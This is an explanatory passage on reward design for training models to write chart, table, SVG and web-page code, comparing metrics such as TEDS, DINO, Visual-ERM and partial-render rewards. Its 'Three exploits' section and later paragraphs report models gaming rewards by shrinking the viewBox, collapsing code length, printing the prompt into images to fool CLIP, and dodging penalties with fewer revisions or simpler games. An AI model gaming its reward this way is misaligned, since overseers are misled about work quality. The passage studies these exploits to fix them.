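The result also depends on what the score measures. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined two common kinds of score. One, TEDS, scores a table by counting the edits needed to turn its code into the reference code. It gave 0.92 out of 1 to a table with wrong headers and numbers. The other compares images using DINO, a vision network that turns each image into a list of features. It gave more than 0.99 to a chart with errors in the colour bar, the positions of the bubbles and the vertical axis.

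TEDS never uses the rendered table, so it misses faults that appear only in the layout. The wrong numbers were in the code, but TEDS counts a few wrong cells in a large table as a small edit. DINO fails because it was trained to disregard small shifts in position and size. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the animal moves slightly to the left, but the same shift in a chart changes the data. For this reason, *Chart2SVG* (2026) compares pixels and the overlap of shapes instead of feature similarity.

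Liu and colleagues trained their own judge, Visual-ERM, to list the visible differences between two images. They made about 340,000 pairs of original and faulty images, partly by inserting errors into correct code and partly by collecting weaker models' mistakes. GPT-5-mini labelled each difference with its type, location and severity, from 1 (such as a slightly different shade) to 3 (such as a reversed trend). For charts, they instructed GPT-5-mini to evaluate only what was visible in the images, not the code.

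In training, the severities for one output add up to S, and the reward is

r = 1 + (1 − S / S_max),

where S_max is the largest total in the batch. The first 1 is for code that renders, and code that doesn't render gets nothing. An output with one error of each severity has S = 6. If the worst output in the batch has S = 12, the reward is 1.5.

### Training on each kind of score

The table shows average scores out of 100 on existing tests. The chart and table policies started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and the drawing policy started from VinciCoder-8B, a model already specialised in such code.

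| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 | – |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM raised scores by 8.4 points on charts and 2.7 on tables. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 4.1 points on drawings, which matches the rise in structural similarity, one component of the drawing score, but the combined score in their results table rose by 3.7.

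The table results are the strongest evidence for judging the rendered image. Training on TEDS raised the policy's TEDS scores by only 0.3 points, while its text moved further from the reference text. Training on Visual-ERM raised TEDS scores by 2.5 to 2.7 points, although Visual-ERM never received the code. These tests measure text and structure directly, so the policy can't have gained by exploiting biases in how Visual-ERM scores images.

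DINO similarity seriously hurt results on tables, where nearly everything depends on exact text, but it provided 6.5 of the 8.4 points gained on charts. When chart training started from VinciCoder, DINO similarity gave about half the gain that Visual-ERM did. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained visual rewards are necessary for this kind of training. The chart results support the weaker claim that a coarse score helps while the pictures still have large faults that it can detect.

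Visual-ERM trains a better policy even though it often misses differences between images or reports differences that aren't there. On 1,335 image pairs with labelled differences, its F1 score was 42.1 out of 100, compared with 5.3 for the model it was built from and 40.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. The test may favour Visual-ERM slightly, because GPT-5-mini labelled its training data and was also one of three models that drafted the test labels, although human reviewers settled the final labels.

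A list of differences is also useful without any training. When the original Qwen model revised its chart code using Visual-ERM's lists, its score rose from 69.6 to 77.6 after three rounds. When it revised its code using its own criticism, the score fell to 65.7.

### Three exploits in drawing code

The learner has unusual influence over what the judge sees, because it writes the code that produces the image. Rodriguez and colleagues found three ways their models raised the reward without drawing better.

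The first used the `viewBox`, which sets the dimensions of an SVG file's drawing area. The researchers' software used these dimensions to choose the resolution of the rendered image, then shrank the target image to match. A model that declared an area of one unit by one unit reduced both images to almost nothing, and the score was high because hardly any detail was left to compare. This resembles the robot hand that blocked the camera, except that here the policy could also shrink the reference image. The researchers fixed it by always rendering at the target's own size.

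The second exploit came from a reward for short code. For a program of length L and a reference program of length L₀, it was

1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)².

If the reference has 1,000 tokens, the length reward is 0.75 for a program of the same length and 1 for any program of 500 tokens or fewer. The reward therefore doesn't discourage shrinking below 500 tokens, and the programs got shorter until the output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues tried penalizing programs shorter than half the reference length, but found it more stable to give the length reward a weight of only 0.1 at first and increase it once the model had learned to draw accurately.

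The third problem appeared when the model drew from a written prompt instead of a target image. The reward came from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP also responds to writing inside images, so the model printed the prompt in the picture. The researchers removed such text before rendering and added a vision-language model as a second judge. Removing all text would also remove the incentive to spell the words on a shop sign correctly, so the second judge is probably the more general fix.

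Checks for reward hacking can easily be too narrow to catch such cases. *CharTide* (2026) tested whether its chart model was scoring better only because more of its code ran. The visual reward per working program also rose during training, which rules out that explanation. But a model that printed its prompt in the picture would have passed this test too, because its code ran and its visual reward went up.

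### Rewards from partial renders

A whole-image score treats every token in a program alike. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, obtained more specific feedback by rendering the drawing after each command. An unfinished SVG file usually needs only a few closing tags before software can display it. If Fⱼ is the similarity to the target after command j, that command's reward is the change it made:

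Δⱼ = Fⱼ − Fⱼ₋₁.

Suppose three commands change the similarity from 0.50 to 0.70, then 0.55, then 0.80. If the final score is above the group's average, ordinary training would reinforce all three commands, even though the partial renders show that the second made the picture worse.

Each token receives credit for the changes that follow it, multiplied by 0.9 for every token in between, so a change ten tokens later counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. Kaduri and colleagues add this credit to the usual advantage from the finished picture. They still need that advantage because a program can improve the picture with every command and stop too early.

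They trained the same four-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tested it on illustrations and icons.

| Reward | Pixel error, illustrations | Pixel error, icons | Tokens per illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.11 | 5.80 | 11,300 |
| Finished picture only | 5.08 | 4.12 | 5,700 |
| Partial renders only | 2.27 | 2.20 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2,500 |

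The reward from the finished picture hardly changed the pixel error on illustrations but improved other measures, such as DINO similarity. People preferred drawings from the combined method to those from the finished-picture reward 74 per cent of the time. In TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, the combined method raised a similarity score from 84.2 to 86.9 and shortened programs from about 1,000 tokens to 600.

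The extra rendering takes about half of each training step, but the method was still ahead when both versions trained for the same amount of time. The method requires that partial programs produce meaningful pictures. It could also undervalue a command that makes the picture worse at first, such as a large dark shape that later commands cover with detail, because improvements count for less the later they come.

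### What the picture leaves out

Some properties of code don't appear in any image of its output. A "Buy" button looks the same whether or not it works. A chart made of labelled bars that a designer can edit can look the same as one made of hundreds of loose fragments. A screenshot of a web page doesn't show whether the page has the labels that screen readers need. Rewards based partly on the code itself can cover some of these properties. *Chart2SVG*, for instance, adds a reward for valid, compact code.

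*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write web pages and took three screenshots of each page, one after it loaded and the others one and two seconds later. A vision-language model scored the three together, so it could detect a frozen animation. If any screenshot failed, the reward was zero. The scoring model also received the request and the code, so it may not have relied on the screenshots, much as some reward models ignored the images they were given.

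The model could use the judge's advice to revise its page. Some revisions made the page worse, so Li and colleagues first tried penalizing them, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that a revision was kept only if it beat the best score so far. Otherwise, the model sampled another, up to ten times.

For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on 300 web tasks rose from 21.6 to 24.9 with the visual reward, to 25.8 with the rule about failed screenshots, and to 27.9 with the rule about revisions. A model other than the training judge assigned these scores. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred the trained model's page on 50 and the original model's on 20.

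The gains were less certain on tests of whether pages worked. With the visual reward but no revisions, the Qwen model's pass rate on one set of tests fell from 65.0 to 63.3 per cent, while a Llama model's rose from 57.5 to 61.8 per cent. The full method raised both pass rates. Three screenshots taken without interacting with the page can show an animation, but not what happens after a click.

### Using the page before scoring it

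Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InterWebCoder*, found that having an agent click through each page during training took 214 seconds per page, the largest share of the training time, and that the agent succeeded only 65.8 per cent of the time. They replaced the agent with test scripts that perform a fixed series of actions, check for the expected changes and compare a screenshot after each action with a reference. This cut the time spent computing rewards by more than 97 per cent. Someone or something must specify the right behaviour in advance for these scripts, and the team built theirs from recordings of an agent using real websites.

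*CogEvol* (2026) uses a simpler probe that finds and operates a page's buttons, sliders and menus, then rewards the share it can confirm as working. The probe must not give credit for changes that would have happened anyway. On a page with a running animation, the picture changes after every click even if the button is broken. *WebUIProof* (2026) combines a visual score and an interaction test with a small bonus for code that handles events, to discourage pages that only "look okay". A model could presumably earn that bonus with code that does nothing useful, so the interaction test matters more.

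Rewarding interactivity can make the rendered images worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model mostly on small browser games. An agent played each game, and a judge scored the results. The model learned to write plainer games with fewer features, keeping a few easily verified interactions, and the judge did not penalize their worse appearance. The researchers then compared each game's best screenshot with one from a reference game and subtracted points if the generated game looked clearly worse.

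They also traced which functions in the code ran during each successful action. When a game scored above its group's average, they gave extra credit to the tokens in those functions, with the most going to the function that carried out the action. They did not do this for failed actions, because the cause of a failure may be code that the model never wrote. The complete method raised accuracy on a separate test of ordinary web pages from 48.8 to 56.9 per cent, and the score on games from 68.8 to 75.3.
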